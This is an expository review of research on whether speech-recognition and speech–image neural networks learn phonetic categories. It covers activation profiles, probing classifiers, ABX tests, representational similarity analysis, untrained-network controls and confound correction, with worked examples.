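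This shows that phone-like selectivity can appear without phone labels. Magnuson and colleagues interpreted it as a phonetic code that emerges on the way from sound to meaning. That is plausible, since the 1,000 words share the same 39 phonemes and a network can learn them more efficiently by reusing its responses to those phonemes. The model's poor performance on new voices is a reason for caution. It recognised 88% of the items it was trained on and 67% of held-out words in familiar voices, but only 33% of words in a voice left out of training, with individual voices ranging from 4% to 78%. Whatever code its units had developed was still closely tied to the sound of particular speakers. A recogniser trained to write letters faces a similar task with real speech and many more voices, and its targets carry some information about pronunciation, unlike this model's random patterns.

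## A recogniser trained to write letters

The word "night" has three phones and five letters, and its g and h match no sound of their own. Nothing in the training data of a letter-writing network marks when each letter belongs. One common way round the missing times is a training rule called connectionist temporal classification, or CTC. At every time step the network assigns a probability to each of 29 symbols: the 26 letters, the space, the apostrophe and a blank that stands for no letter. Merging repeated symbols and then deleting the blanks turns a string of symbols into text, so "nn-igh-t" and "n-i-ghtt" both become "night" (the hyphen is the blank). The probability of a transcript l for a recording x adds up every string π that reduces to it:

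p(l | x) = Σ_π y₁(π₁) · y₂(π₂) · … · y_T(π_T),

where y_t(k) is the network's probability for symbol k at step t. Training raises this total.

Suppose a recording lasts two steps, and the network gives "a" a probability of 0.6 at the first and 0.5 at the second, with the blank taking the rest. The transcript "a" can come from the strings "aa", "a-" and "-a", which have probabilities of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.20, so it scores 0.80. This sum doesn't favour early or late letters, so a trained network may output a letter well before or after the sound it stands for. That makes it hard to know which activations belong to which sound.

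Krug, Stober and colleagues at the University of Magdeburg looked for phones inside a recogniser of this type in a series of papers from 2018 to 2021. They used a version of Wav2Letter, a network made entirely of convolutional layers that operate along the time axis. The version in their 2021 paper, *Analyzing and Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Speech Recognition*, has 12 layers: nine with 256 units each, two with 2,048 and an output layer with 29. Each output depends on 206 frames of spectrogram, somewhat under two seconds. An activation in layer 5 depends on 96 frames, about three quarters of a second, long enough to include several neighbouring phones.

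### Building an activation profile

The group developed its method over four papers. Krug and Stober (2018), in *Introspection for convolutional automatic speech recognition*, averaged stretches of spectrogram, each centred on the moment that most influenced the predicted letter. Krug (2018), in *Neuron Activation Profiles for Interpreting Convolutional Speech Recognition Models*, examined the hidden layers to find out whether the recogniser learns phonemes as an intermediate step towards letters. These neuron activation profiles (NAPs) were not aligned in time. The method sorted each unit's averages by size, which preserves how strongly the unit responds to a sound but discards when it responds. Krug and Stober (2020), in *Gradient-Adjusted Neuron Activation Profiles for Comprehensive Introspection of Convolutional Speech Recognition Models*, restored the alignment and added a mask (GradNAPs).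 The 2021 paper refined both steps and renamed the result saliency-adjusted profiles, or SNAPs.

To compute a SNAP, Krug and colleagues first cut the recordings into windows of 206 frames, about 330,000 in all. For each window x they stored the activations A(x) of every layer. They also took z, the score of whichever symbol the network ranked highest at the centre of the window, and calculated how sensitive it was to each activation:

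S(x) = ∂z / ∂A(x).

This derivative is the gradient. The time step that matters most for the prediction is the one where |S| × A is largest. The product is large only when a unit is active and also influences the symbol. Isolated high gradients are often artefacts, so the researchers averaged neighbouring values before searching for the maximum. They then shifted the activations to centre that time step, cropping one side and filling the other with zeros, and shifted the gradients by the same amount.

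Next they averaged the aligned activations over all windows belonging to one phone and subtracted the average over all windows, which leaves what is distinctive about the phone. The last step is the mask. Krug (2024), in *Neuroscience-Inspired Analysis and Visualization of Deep Neural Networks*, a dissertation that brings the series together, gives the formulas. If S̄ is the average size of the aligned gradients for a phone, Ā the average of its aligned activations and Ā_all the average over everything, then

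M = (S̄ − min S̄) / (max S̄ − min S̄)

profile = M × (Ā − Ā_all).

Suppose three units have average activations of 5, 2 and 4 for [p], and 5, 1 and 1 over all sounds, with average gradients of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Subtracting the overall averages from the [p] averages gives 0, 1 and 3. Rescaling the gradients to run from 0 to 1 gives 1, 0.5 and 0, and multiplying the two sets of numbers gives the profile (0, 0.5, 0). The first unit scores zero because it responds no more strongly to [p] than to the average sound. The third responds most distinctively to [p], but scores zero because it has the least influence on the output.

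Each phone has its own mask, so two profiles can differ because the gradients differ, even where the activations are the same. The distances between profiles therefore combine differences in gradients with differences in activations.

For the output layer, the 2021 profiles use the raw scores from which the network computes its letter probabilities. In 2018 the group had used the probabilities themselves, which are close to 1 for one letter and close to 0 for the rest. This made the letter profiles almost equally distant from one another, as one-phone labels are, so clustering could not show which letters were similar.

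The input layer's "activations" are just the spectrogram, so a phonetician can check the profiles by eye. The profile for [ae], the vowel of "cat", had bands of high energy near 700 and 1,900 Hz. The profile for [aa], the vowel of "cot", had them near 700 and 1,200 Hz. For [t], the energy dropped suddenly at all frequencies. These patterns are as expected, but broader because the averages combine many speakers. The profile for the letter a looked more like [ae] than [aa], presumably because [ae] is the more common pronunciation and dominated the average. Because common sounds can dominate an average in this way, Krug and colleagues computed profiles for single phones rather than whole classes such as vowels.

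### Checking the alignment

If the alignment often picks the wrong moment, the profile for [p] will include a good deal of activity from the sounds before or after it. We can't check this directly in a network that outputs letters, because one letter can correctly match several phones. Krug and colleagues therefore trained two networks, one with 12 layers and a shallow one with six, to output TIMIT's phone symbols. They then compared each predicted phone with the hand-made label at the moment the alignment picked.

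| | Shallow network | 12-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted phone at the centre before alignment | 3.7% | 3.6% |
| Predicted phone at the centre after alignment | 59.3% | 38.8% |
| Predicted phone within 16 milliseconds of the centre | 80.3% | 58.6% |
| Average error | 26 ms | 37 ms |

The best possible score was 93.6%, because the predicted phone did not occur in the other windows. The method works fairly well for the shallow network, and a minority of misplaced windows need not change an average much. The deeper network did worse, and six of its seven worst-aligned symbols were the silent closures of stops.

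Krug and colleagues blamed overfitting, in which a network memorises its training recordings and relies on details peculiar to them. The error counts in Krug's dissertation support this explanation. The 12-layer phone network made 0.15 errors per sentence on its training recordings and 15.8 on new ones. The shallow network made 0.59 and 15.1 errors, so it had memorised nearly as much. The letter network had the same problem, with 0.23 wrong letters per sentence on its training recordings and 8.9 on new ones. The profiles use both sets of recordings, and the network had trained on nearly three quarters of the sentences.

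There is only an informal check for the letter network. Windows in which it predicted the letter b very rarely had [b] or its closure at the centre before alignment, but most did afterwards.

### A test with a known answer

Nobody knows in advance how a network trained only on letters should group phones, so Krug and colleagues built a network where they could at least predict which layer would group them best. They took the five lower layers of the shallow phone network, added seven new layers on top, and trained the new layers to write letters while keeping the lower five fixed. In another version, they then trained all 12 layers. Because layer 5 was the last layer trained on phones, they expected phones to cluster best there, and better than in layer 5 of a network trained on letters from the start.

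They clustered the phone profiles in every layer and cut each tree at four heights, the 87th, 90th, 93rd and 96th percentiles of the distances. Higher cuts give fewer clusters. In layer 5, the letter network had the lowest silhouette score averaged over the four cuts, as expected. It scored 0.09, compared with 0.15 for the network with fixed lower layers and 0.16 for the one whose lower layers had adjusted. But all three scores are low, since the maximum is 1, and the largest difference between the networks was in the output layer, where the letter network scored higher than the one with fixed layers, 0.31 to 0.21.

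The result also depended on the cutting height. At the two higher cuts, the scores of the phone-trained networks rose sharply from layer 4 to layer 5, as predicted. At the two lower cuts, the letter network outscored them. A researcher who had tried only the 87th percentile would have concluded the opposite. Krug and colleagues concluded that the silhouette score can reveal where a network encodes phones, and advised trying several heights.

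The cuts that gave the expected answer have a further problem. At the 96th percentile, layer 5 of the network with fixed lower layers had one large cluster, and every other cluster contained only one or two phones. A high score for such a grouping mostly reflects a few phones that lie far from the rest, which is the outlier problem Rousseeuw warned about. Krug and colleagues recognised this problem elsewhere in the same paper. When they clustered letters instead of phones in the letter network, layer 5 got the best score of any layer, but the only distinct cluster was the letter j by itself. The network had predicted j in just 160 windows, and they dismissed the score as an artefact. The high score for phones may also be an artefact.

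In the letter network, layers 4 and 5 had the same number of clusters at the 96th percentile but grouped the phones differently. Between the two layers, 35.4% of all pairs of phones went from sharing a cluster to being in separate ones, or the reverse. How large a reorganisation this is depends on how many pairs shared a cluster in each layer. If 23% did, two unrelated groupings would disagree on 2 × 0.23 × 0.77 = 35.4% of pairs. If the share were much higher, the same figure would mean that the groupings had a lot in common.

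### Sound classes in layer 5

Layer 5 of the letter network had the lowest silhouette scores for phones of any layer, but its clusters still made phonetic sense. At the 87th percentile, one cluster contained the nasals [n] and [ng] (the last sound of "sing"). Another contained the fricatives [s], [z], [sh] and [zh] (the middle consonant of "measure"). A third contained only the stops [k], [p], [b] and [g]. Several others contained similar vowels, along with vowel-like consonants. English spelling does not mark [s] and [sh] as fricatives, or [k] and [b] as stops.

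The match is partial. The stop cluster lacked [t] and [d], two of the six English stops, and the nasal [m] was not with [n] and [ng]. Krug notes that the class names describe which sounds are overrepresented in a cluster, and that some clusters are mixed. No one calculated how often clusters this tidy would arise by chance or in a network with random weights, a control that a later study of speech and images included.

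In layer 12, the output layer, the clusters matched no phonetic class, although the symbol for a pause stood well apart. All the vowel letters did form one cluster, and letters that often spell hissing sounds formed another, but p was far from b, and t from d. Krug and colleagues suggested that letters end up close together when the network cannot easily distinguish them. English spelling makes this plausible for vowels. The weak vowel that begins "about" can be written with any of the vowel letters, so when the network gives one of them a high score, the others are likely to score well too. If so, closeness in the output layer reflects uncertainty about spelling more than similarity of sound.

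### An earlier network with a different pattern

In 2020, Krug and Stober had instead found similar phonetic classes only near the output, from layer 10 onwards in an 11-layer version of the recogniser. The phone silhouette scores fell from the input to layer 5 and peaked in layer 9, but the clusters there were large and did not separate the classes. Krug and Stober concluded that researchers cannot use the score to locate the layer where meaningful classes emerge, and that phonetic similarity is not the main factor distinguishing the network's responses.

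| | 2020 network | 2021 letter network |
|---|---|---|
| Training speech | LibriSpeech, a large audiobook collection | TIMIT, a few hours of read sentences |
| Source of phone labels | inferred from the spelling | annotated by phoneticians |
| Layers | 11 | 12 |
| Cutting heights | 75th to 95th percentile | 87th to 96th percentile |
| Phone silhouette score | highest in layer 9 | lowest in layer 5 |
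| Phonetic classes | from layer 10 | in layer 5, none in layer 12 |

One extra layer is unlikely to explain this. The change in the profile method probably doesn't either, because the 2018 profiles, which used no alignment or mask, also showed the classes from layer 10 in the same network. In 2021 the researchers closely examined the clusters of only layers 4, 5 and 12, so layers 10 and 11 of that network could also have contained classes. This may explain part of the conflict, but not the difference between the output layers.

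The training data are a better candidate explanation. A network that has memorised a few thousand sentences relies less on a general mapping from sounds to letters, and any order in its upper layers may be specific to those sentences. LibriSpeech has about 1,000 hours of speech, far too much to memorise.

The labels differ just as much. LibriSpeech has no phone annotation, so the group used a second network, trained on a pronouncing dictionary, to translate letters into phonemes. Nobody could check whether the speaker had produced the labelled phoneme at that moment. Labels derived from spelling also follow the letters more closely than labels derived from listening. If the transcript has a p in most of the windows labelled /p/, the /p/ profile will look orderly near the output simply because the network outputs letters. This could make phonetic classes seem to emerge late in the network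 even if earlier layers organised the sounds better.

### Grouping sounds and telling them apart

A good recogniser has to distinguish /p/ from /b/, or it will confuse "pat" with "bat", so it is unclear what a similarity test should show. In the letter network, Krug and colleagues took clusters of similar phones as a sign that the network encodes broad classes of sound. In the network with phone-trained layers, they also took the single large cluster in layer 5 as a sign of good encoding, reasoning that the phones were spread evenly and the network could distinguish each from all the others. They explained the distance between the letters p and b in the output layer similarly.

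Both readings are reasonable, but together they leave little that could count against the network. Similar activations for similar sounds can be taken to show that it has learned classes, and different activations that it has learned to discriminate between them. Only a grouping of unrelated sounds would count against it, and even that might reflect some property of speech that phoneticians do not use.

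The silhouette score cannot settle whether the network has learned phonetic categories. The table gives the distances between the average activations for two stops, /p/ and /b/, and two fricatives, /s/ and /z/, in three invented layers. The stops are one cluster and the fricatives are the other.

| Invented layer | /p/ to /b/ and /s/ to /z/ | Any stop to any fricative | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
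| A | 0.1 | 5 | 0.98 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 9 | 0.67 |

Suppose that individual examples of each sound scatter by about 0.5 around their average. In layer A, which has the best score, the examples of /p/ and /b/ overlap almost completely. In layer B, which has the worst, all four sounds are easy to tell apart. Layer C shows that a layer can group sounds by class and still keep them distinct. How easily sounds can be told apart depends on the distance between their averages relative to the scatter around them, and an activation profile leaves out the scatter.

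Krug's dissertation reasons that a person would expect a spoken "a" and "e" to produce more similar activations than either does with a "t", and without that pattern would have reason to doubt that the recogniser relies on acoustic concepts. But the phone-trained layer 5, which was trained on phones like the four layers below it, has clusters that reflect sound classes less clearly than those in layer 5 of the network trained without phone labels. A lack of clusters is therefore weak evidence that a network has not learned phones. The dissertation also acknowledges that no benchmark gives the true similarities between sounds. The phone-trained layers showed where to expect phone information, but not how similar [p] and [b] should be.

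### Reading phones from the layers with a probe

A more direct way to test whether a layer distinguishes phones is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to identify the phone from the layer's activations. In *Analyzing Hidden Representations in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Belinkov and Glass (2017) did this with DeepSpeech2, another network trained with CTC to output letters. They hypothesised that such a network must form something like phonetic units to transcribe speech. For instance, to write "bought", it has to learn that the g does not stand for /g/.

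DeepSpeech2 has two convolution layers followed by seven recurrent layers, which pass information both forwards and backwards between time steps. Belinkov and Glass also tested a lighter version with five recurrent layers of a different type. Both networks had been trained on LibriSpeech, and they got 12% and 15% of words wrong, respectively, on its clean test recordings. The researchers froze the networks, ran TIMIT through them and trained a separate probe on each layer to assign one of 60 phone symbols to each frame. Always answering [s], the most frequent symbol, would be right 7.25% of the time.

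Every layer scored above that figure, so phone information was present throughout, but accuracy did not rise steadily with depth. The spectrogram alone gave fairly good results and the first convolution layer improved on them, but accuracy dropped sharply in the second. It then climbed through the recurrent layers to 33.67% in the fifth, and fell again in the sixth and seventh. The lighter network followed the same pattern and reached 37.77% in its third recurrent layer. In the phone-label networks of the previous section, by contrast, deeper layers separated phones better.

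Some of the drop at the second convolution layer comes from the lower time resolution. Each convolution layer halves the number of frames, so after the second there is one every 40 milliseconds, and a short stop burst can share a frame with the vowel after it. The probe also has fewer examples. When Belinkov and Glass ran the layers without reducing the number of frames, the second convolution layer still did much worse than the first, but accuracy changed more smoothly across the recurrent layers and declined less at the end. Giving the probe several neighbouring frames raised its accuracy by 10 to 15 percentage points and left the overall pattern much the same.

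The larger network produced more accurate transcripts, but phones were harder to identify from its recurrent layers than from the lighter network's. A recogniser can therefore improve without individual frames in its upper layers carrying more phonetic information. Belinkov and Glass suggested that the larger network's upper layers deal more with sequences of letters.

They also trained probes to identify six broad classes: vowels, stops, fricatives, nasals, glides and affricates (consonants like the "ch" in "chin", which begin as a stop and end as a fricative). Again, the probes were most accurate on the spectrogram and the first convolution layer. This weakens the claim that the network learned the classes, since a small classifier could identify them more accurately from the input than from any recurrent layer. The deeper layers did not produce a more abstract representation in which the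 classes were easier to distinguish.

For each class, Belinkov and Glass also calculated one F-measure for recognising the class and another for distinguishing the phones within it, a separation the silhouette score cannot make. For most classes, both were lower at the fifth recurrent layer than in the spectrogram. Both rose for affricates, perhaps because the network has to take in a longer stretch of sound to recognise a stop that turns into a fricative. For nasals, the fifth recurrent layer was better than the spectrogram for telling one nasal from another but worse for telling nasals from other sounds. One would expect this from a network that has to choose between the letters m and n but is not rewarded for identifying both as nasals.

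*Analyzing Phonetic and Graphemic Representations in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition* (Belinkov, Ali and Glass, 2019) repeated the work on two English collections and on an Arabic recogniser trained on 700 hours of Al Jazeera broadcasts. Accuracy rose and fell across the layers in nearly the same way in all three. Accuracy for individual manners and places of articulation also changed similarly in the two languages. The correlation across layers was 0.98 between English labial consonants and Arabic bilabials, but only 0.16 for sounds made in the throat, where the two languages have different consonants.

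The follow-up also trained probes to predict both letters and phones, to test whether phone accuracy declines at the top because the last layers encode letters instead. From the second-last recurrent layer to the last, phone accuracy fell by a relative 5.5% on LibriSpeech and letter accuracy by 4.4%. In Arabic, the falls were 12.9% and 10.6%. The top layer shifts slightly towards letters, but it loses information about both, so this shift explains only a small part of the decline.

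Another possibility is that the upper layers hold more information about the surrounding speech. The activations at one moment reflect the preceding sounds as well as the current one. Probes could identify a phone up to three places back with only a moderate loss of accuracy. The recurrent layers in this study ran only forwards, and accuracy fell quickly for even the next phone. Extra context does not fully explain the decline either, because accuracy at the top layer usually fell for earlier and later phones too.

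Belinkov and colleagues found, on LibriSpeech, that phone information was lost near the output. This agrees with the 2021 letter network, whose last layer had no phonetic clusters, but not with the 2020 network. The 2020 network was also trained on LibriSpeech, so a larger corpus does not by itself produce clear phonetic structure near the output. Belinkov and colleagues took their phone labels from software that matched a pronunciation to the sound. The networks and measurements differ, so this is not conclusive, but it strengthens the suspicion that the phonetic classes in the 2020 network's late layers are partly due to labels inferred from spelling.

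## A speech and image model, and the control of an untrained network

Alishahi and colleagues used a network trained to match spoken captions to pictures. Unlike a network trained to write letters, which gets some phonetic information from its transcripts, it received no text. Any phone categories it has must come from the sound itself or from the need to tell words apart. For example, "a bear in a tree" and "a pear in a tree" differ by a single phoneme but describe different pictures.

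The captions came from MS COCO, a collection of photographs with written descriptions, and a speech synthesiser read them aloud. The network takes in 13 MFCCs per frame. One convolution layer and five recurrent layers of 512 units process them, and a last step takes a weighted average over time to give one vector for the whole caption, called its embedding. An image classifier trained beforehand supplies a vector for each picture, which the network maps into the same space. Training then pulls a caption u towards its own picture i and away from the others. For each wrong caption u′ and wrong picture i′, the penalties are

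max[0, α + d(u, i) − d(u′, i)] and max[0, α + d(u, i) − d(u, i′)],

where d is cosine distance and α is a fixed margin. Suppose the margin is 0.2 and a caption lies 0.3 from its own picture. A wrong picture at 0.4 costs 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.1, while one at 0.6 costs nothing because it is already far enough away.

### The ABX test

An ABX test uses three recordings. B and X share a sound that A lacks, and the test counts how often X is closer to B than to A. Guessing would be right half the time. The test doesn't train a classifier, so a good score cannot be due to what a probe learned in training.

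In an example from Alishahi and colleagues, A is "be", B is "me" and X is "my". "Me" and "my" share a consonant, while "be" and "my" share no sounds. A layer passes if the Euclidean distance from "be" to "my" is larger than the distance from "me" to "my". The two /m/s differ because a speaker's mouth is already moving towards the vowel during the consonant, which makes the test harder. The roles can be swapped to test vowels, so that A is "my", B is "me" and X is "be", and the shared sound is the vowel of "me" and "be". The researchers built every possible triple from the consonant-vowel syllables of American English, excluding syllables that they could not spell unambiguously for the synthesiser, which gave 34,288 triples.

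| Representation | Share of triples correct |
|---|---|
| MFCC input | 0.72 |
| Convolution layer | 0.73 |
| Recurrent layer 1 | 0.83 |
| Recurrent layer 2 | 0.84 |
| Recurrent layer 3 | 0.80 |
| Recurrent layer 4 | 0.77 |
| Recurrent layer 5 | 0.75 |
| Final embedding | 0.67 |

The MFCC input alone is enough to classify 72% of the triples correctly. The second recurrent layer reduces the error rate from 28% to 16%, but most of that improvement is gone by the fifth layer, and the final embedding does worse than the MFCCs.

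Many of the triples are easy because they contrast sounds from different classes, such as the nasal /m/ and the stop /b/, which sound very different. The test is harder when both sounds belong to the same class, as with "pea", "tea" and "tie", where the layer has to separate /p/ from /t/. The layers again beat the MFCCs on these triples. Vowels were the easiest to tell apart, but accuracy on them fell most steeply in the higher layers. Accuracy on fricatives and approximants started low and peaked around the second recurrent layer.

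Alishahi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a linear classifier on each layer to identify phonemes, using 5,000 captions. The classifier was most accurate on the first two recurrent layers. It was much less accurate on the input MFCCs, though still far better than always guessing the most common phoneme, which would be wrong 89% of the time. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the classifier received 13 averaged numbers for the MFCCs and 512 for a recurrent layer. The researchers also suspected that averaging over each phoneme's duration had lowered accuracy on the MFCCs.

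The drop at the top of the network fits the task, because matching captions to pictures depends on meaning, and different words can mean the same thing. To test this, the researchers took 25 pairs of synonyms, swapped one word for the other in the captions, and trained a classifier to detect which word a caption contained. The classifier made few errors on any recurrent layer but relatively many on the final embedding. So the last step discards much of the sound of a word and keeps more of its meaning.

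### Similarity inherited from the input

When Alishahi and colleagues clustered the average activations in the first recurrent layer, the tree matched the phonetic classes fairly well. The main exception was that the voiced stops /b/ and /g/ mixed with rounded back vowels such as the /u/ of "moo". The researchers pointed out that these sounds share lip movements or tongue positions. Acoustic similarity could also explain the mixing, because voiced stops have a low hum during the closure and the vowel of "moo" has its first two formants low in the spectrum. The clustering doesn't show which explanation is correct.

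The MFCCs already matched the classes to some extent before any layer had processed the sound, which complicates the idea that training produced the clusters. Agreement with the classes fell from the MFCCs to the convolution layer, then rose markedly in the first recurrent layer.

As the first section mentioned, distances in every layer correlated with distances in the MFCCs. This matters because a layer that merely copied its input would show the same clusters without having learned them. Even in a layer with random weights, similar inputs tend to give similar outputs, because each unit adds up nearly the same numbers with the same weights.

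But a correlation with the input does not prove that the network merely passed the similarity on. De Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*, measured the same kind of correlation at successive points in the training of networks on Dutch speech. In the network whose progress they plot in detail, the match with MFCC distances rose sharply over the first 10,000 training steps and then levelled off. That network takes in the raw waveform, so it had to learn to bring out acoustic similarity that is already present in the input to an MFCC-based network.

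### Comparing two sets of distances

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates distances in one space with distances in another. It came from neuroscience, where researchers wanted to compare brain recordings with computer models even though no point in the brain corresponds to any particular unit in a model. *Correlating neural and symbolic representations of language* (Chrupała and Alishahi, 2019) adapted it to linguistic descriptions such as grammatical trees. Researchers choose a set of items, calculate the similarity of every pair in each space, and correlate the two lists, counting each pair once and leaving out each item's comparison with itself.

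We can label each pair of the four invented sounds from the first section 0 if both sounds are in the same class and 1 if they are in different classes. The correlation between these labels and the six Euclidean distances is 0.98.

A probe may separate /p/ from /b/ using a single direction in a layer, whatever else the layer encodes. RSA, like clustering, uses the whole layer, so anything else the activations encode lowers the score. Chrupała and Alishahi give the example of sentence length, which a classifier may predict almost perfectly from a layer even when the distances between its activations have little to do with length. In speech networks, speaker identity can likewise lower the RSA score for phonemes that a probe separates well.

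ABX also compares distances, but it only measures which of two is larger, and it uses triples chosen so that little else varies. In *Discrete representations in neural models of spoken language*, Higy, Gelderloos and colleagues (2021) describe RSA as more general and less controlled than ABX. They tested whether the two methods agree on networks that convert speech into sequences of discrete codes. In a speech and image network, ABX scores on three-phoneme snippets correlated only 0.16 with RSA scores on whole utterances. When they ran RSA on the same snippets, the correlation was 0.93, so the length of the test items mattered more than the choice of method.

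### Four measures on trained and untrained networks

Phonemes may be easier to decode from a network's activations than from its input even if training did not cause the difference. Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020), in *Analyzing analytical methods*, noted that none of the earlier studies they reviewed had tried to decode phonemes from an untrained copy of the network it examined. Those studies included the 2017 work on captions and pictures and Belinkov and Glass's probes of DeepSpeech2. An untrained copy is easy to make, and any phone structure in it comes from the input and the architecture.

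They compared trained and untrained versions of three networks. The first was a Transformer speech recogniser, in which the activations at each time step combine information from all time steps in the layer below. Trained on LibriSpeech, it got 2.6% of words wrong on clean test recordings. The second was a recurrent network that matched pictures to captions, this time spoken by people. The third was built to resemble the second as closely as possible, with nearly the same recurrent layers, but it learned to transcribe the captions. It did this poorly, getting 24.4% of words wrong.

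The researchers applied probes and representational similarity analysis (RSA) to both single frames and whole utterances. The frame-level probe predicted the phoneme at one time step. For frame-level RSA, they calculated the cosine similarity between the activations of paired frames, then correlated these similarities with labels of 1 for pairs with the same phoneme and 0 for the rest. They used each frame in only one pair to keep the similarities independent.

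For whole utterances, they first combined the activations over time into a single vector, usually by averaging. The probe then had to say which phonemes occurred anywhere in the utterance. RSA correlated the similarity of two utterances' vectors with the similarity of their phoneme strings a and b,

sim(a, b) = 1 − L(a, b) / max(|a|, |b|),

where L is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other, and |a| is the number of phonemes in a. "Cat" becomes "scat" with one insertion, and the longer word has four phonemes, so their similarity is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. "Cat" and "dog" have no phoneme in common and score 0.

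| Measure | Gap between trained and untrained: Transformer | Gap between trained and untrained: recurrent networks |
|---|---|---|
| Frame-level probe | clear | small |
| Frame-level RSA | barely any | barely any |
| Utterance-level probe | clear | clear |
| Utterance-level RSA | clear | clear |

Most scores on untrained networks were well above zero, and some came close to those of the trained networks. The researchers wrote that if they had used only the frame-level probe, they would have concluded that training has little effect on phone information in recurrent networks.

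This weakens the 2017 probe result. That network was also recurrent, so much of its advantage over the MFCCs could come from its architecture. The pattern across its layers is better evidence of an effect of training. Phonemes became easier to decode with depth in the untrained recurrent networks of 2020, but harder to decode above the second recurrent layer in the trained 2017 network. The comparison is not exact, because the two studies used different types of recurrent layer.

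### Why random weights help a probe

Random processing cannot add information about the sound, but it can make phonemes easier for a linear probe to read, because the probe can use only what a weighted sum of its inputs can express. An untrained recurrent layer randomly combines the current activations of the layer below with its own activations from a moment earlier. A layer of 2,048 units fed by 39 input numbers produces many such combinations, and some happen to suit the probe. The layer also retains some information about the recent past, which helps because a burst of noise is easier to identify as a /t/ if the activations still reflect the silence before it. Each further layer repeats the mixing, which probably explains why the probe's scores rose with depth.

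Engineers have long used this effect deliberately. In an echo state network, they leave the recurrent connections random and train only the final readout, which avoids most of the computation needed for training.

In an untrained Transformer, by contrast, the first layer already combines every time step in the utterance with random weights. These weights don't favour the neighbouring frames, which are the useful ones, so the activations are close to random. More layers of the same kind do not help, and the probe's scores stayed flat from the bottom layer to the top.

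Because of these differences, researchers have to measure the performance of an untrained network separately for each design.

### Frames or whole utterances

Chrupała and colleagues thought a good measure should give clearly different results for trained and untrained networks, so they recommended adding utterance-level measures to the usual frame-level probes. They also advised against relying on any single method.

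The first piece of advice needs some care because frame-level RSA has a statistical disadvantage, which they suggested as a possible cause of its low scores. Two randomly chosen frames rarely have the same phoneme, so the label that marks a match is nearly always 0, and a correlation with such a label can't easily be high. Suppose that matching pairs are, on average, one standard deviation more similar than other pairs. The correlation is 0.45 if half the pairs match, but only 0.21 if 5% do. The failure of frame-level RSA may therefore be weak evidence about whether the network learned phonemes.

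Part of the gap between the trained and untrained networks on the utterance-level measures appears because averaging over an utterance makes the control worse. In an untrained recurrent network, the vectors cancel out to nearly zero when averaged, which leaves little for any method to find. Also, two captions that share several words have similar phoneme strings, so a network that recognises whole words could score well without having separate phoneme categories.

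These measures also did not test for sound classes. The frame-level labels do not mark /p/ and /b/ as similar, and the string measure counts every substitution as one error. The 2020 study established that training makes activations reflect which phonemes an utterance contains, but not whether training also groups the stops together.

### Removing a confound

A trained network's vectors can match the phoneme strings clearly better than an untrained copy's even if the network has not learned phonetic categories. In the picture-matching network, captions for similar pictures should have similar vectors, because training rewards this. Such captions also tend to share words, and so phonemes. The network's vectors could therefore match the phoneme strings merely because both depend on what the pictures show.

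The standard way to deal with such a confound is partial correlation, which measures how two quantities are related after allowing for a third. If x is similarity in the activations, y similarity in the phoneme labels and z similarity in the suspected confound, then

r(xy given z) = (r_xy − r_xz · r_yz) / √[(1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)].

In an invented example, two layers have similarities that correlate 0.6 with the labels, and similarity in the acoustic input (z) correlates 0.7 with the labels. The first layer correlates 0.8 with the input, so its partial correlation is (0.6 − 0.56)/0.43, or about 0.09. The second correlates only 0.4 with the input, so its partial correlation is (0.6 − 0.28)/0.65, or about 0.49. Plain RSA would give both layers the same score, although the input can explain nearly all of the first layer's score.

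Chrupała and colleagues used the coefficient of partial determination. They predicted phoneme-string similarity from picture similarity alone, then from picture similarity and activations together, and calculated the proportion by which the error fell. With a single added predictor, this equals the square of the partial correlation. In the top recurrent layers, the activations still improved the prediction substantially, so picture similarity did not fully explain the relationship between activations and phoneme strings.

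The same calculation with MFCC similarity in place of picture similarity would have addressed the worry about inherited structure, but neither the 2017 nor the 2020 study did it. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) did something close to it for networks that classify images, in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*. Using a relative of RSA, they compared first-layer similarities and got 0.99 for two networks with heavily randomised weights and 0.95 for two networks with related training. When they subtracted the part of each network's similarities that the input predicted, the random pair fell to 0.43 and the trained pair to 0.72, so the trained pair now scored higher, as expected. The correction helped mainly in the early layers.

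Stops are alike partly because they sound alike, so subtracting the input also removes phonetic structure that a recogniser may well use. The correction is right for deciding what the network added, but too strict for deciding whether the classes are present. The result also depends on how well the chosen measure captures the input. MFCCs discard pitch, for instance, so any similarity in pitch would survive the correction and look like the network's own contribution.

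A newer method allows for several confounds at once. An ordinary probe predicts features from a layer's activations. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) instead predict the activations from known features, including acoustic measurements, phone probabilities and speaker identity. They then leave out one kind of feature and measure how much more of the activations goes unexplained. If leaving out the phone features makes no difference when the acoustic features are included, the phone features add nothing to the acoustic ones. In wav2vec 2.0, a widely used self-supervised model, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the phone with 70.3%, but Shen and colleagues point out that these accuracies do not show which of the two shapes the activations more. *Do speech foundation models really learn words?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to words,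 removing phoneme information from the activations before testing for them.

### Who adopted the control

In 2021, Higy and colleagues, two of whom had worked with Chrupała on the 2020 study, also tested untrained copies of their picture-matching network. Trained and untrained networks differed widely in their RSA scores but much less in their ABX scores. This matters for the 2017 ABX figures, which had no untrained control. The best trained networks reached RSA scores of only about 0.3 against phoneme strings, and Higy and colleagues called the match with phonemes moderate at best. *Visually grounded models of spoken language* (2021), a survey of networks trained on speech and images, repeats the advice to test an untrained version.

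Others did not take it up at once. The 2021 analysis of the letter-writing network by Krug and colleagues, for one, lacked it.

Studies of self-supervised models have used more varied controls. Martin, Gauthier and colleagues (2023), in *Probing self-supervised speech models for phonetic and phonemic information*, compared the speech model HuBERT with an untrained copy, a version trained on non-speech sounds, and a spectrogram. Probes on the untrained copy did better than chance but worse than on either trained version. Both trained versions reached nearly perfect scores in their middle layers, so that result required training on sound but not on speech. De Heer Kloots and colleagues used only a non-speech model as their baseline, which is a stricter test than random weights for claims about speech. Most of their measures of linguistic structure, including phone clustering, began to exceed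 this baseline after about 10,000 training steps.

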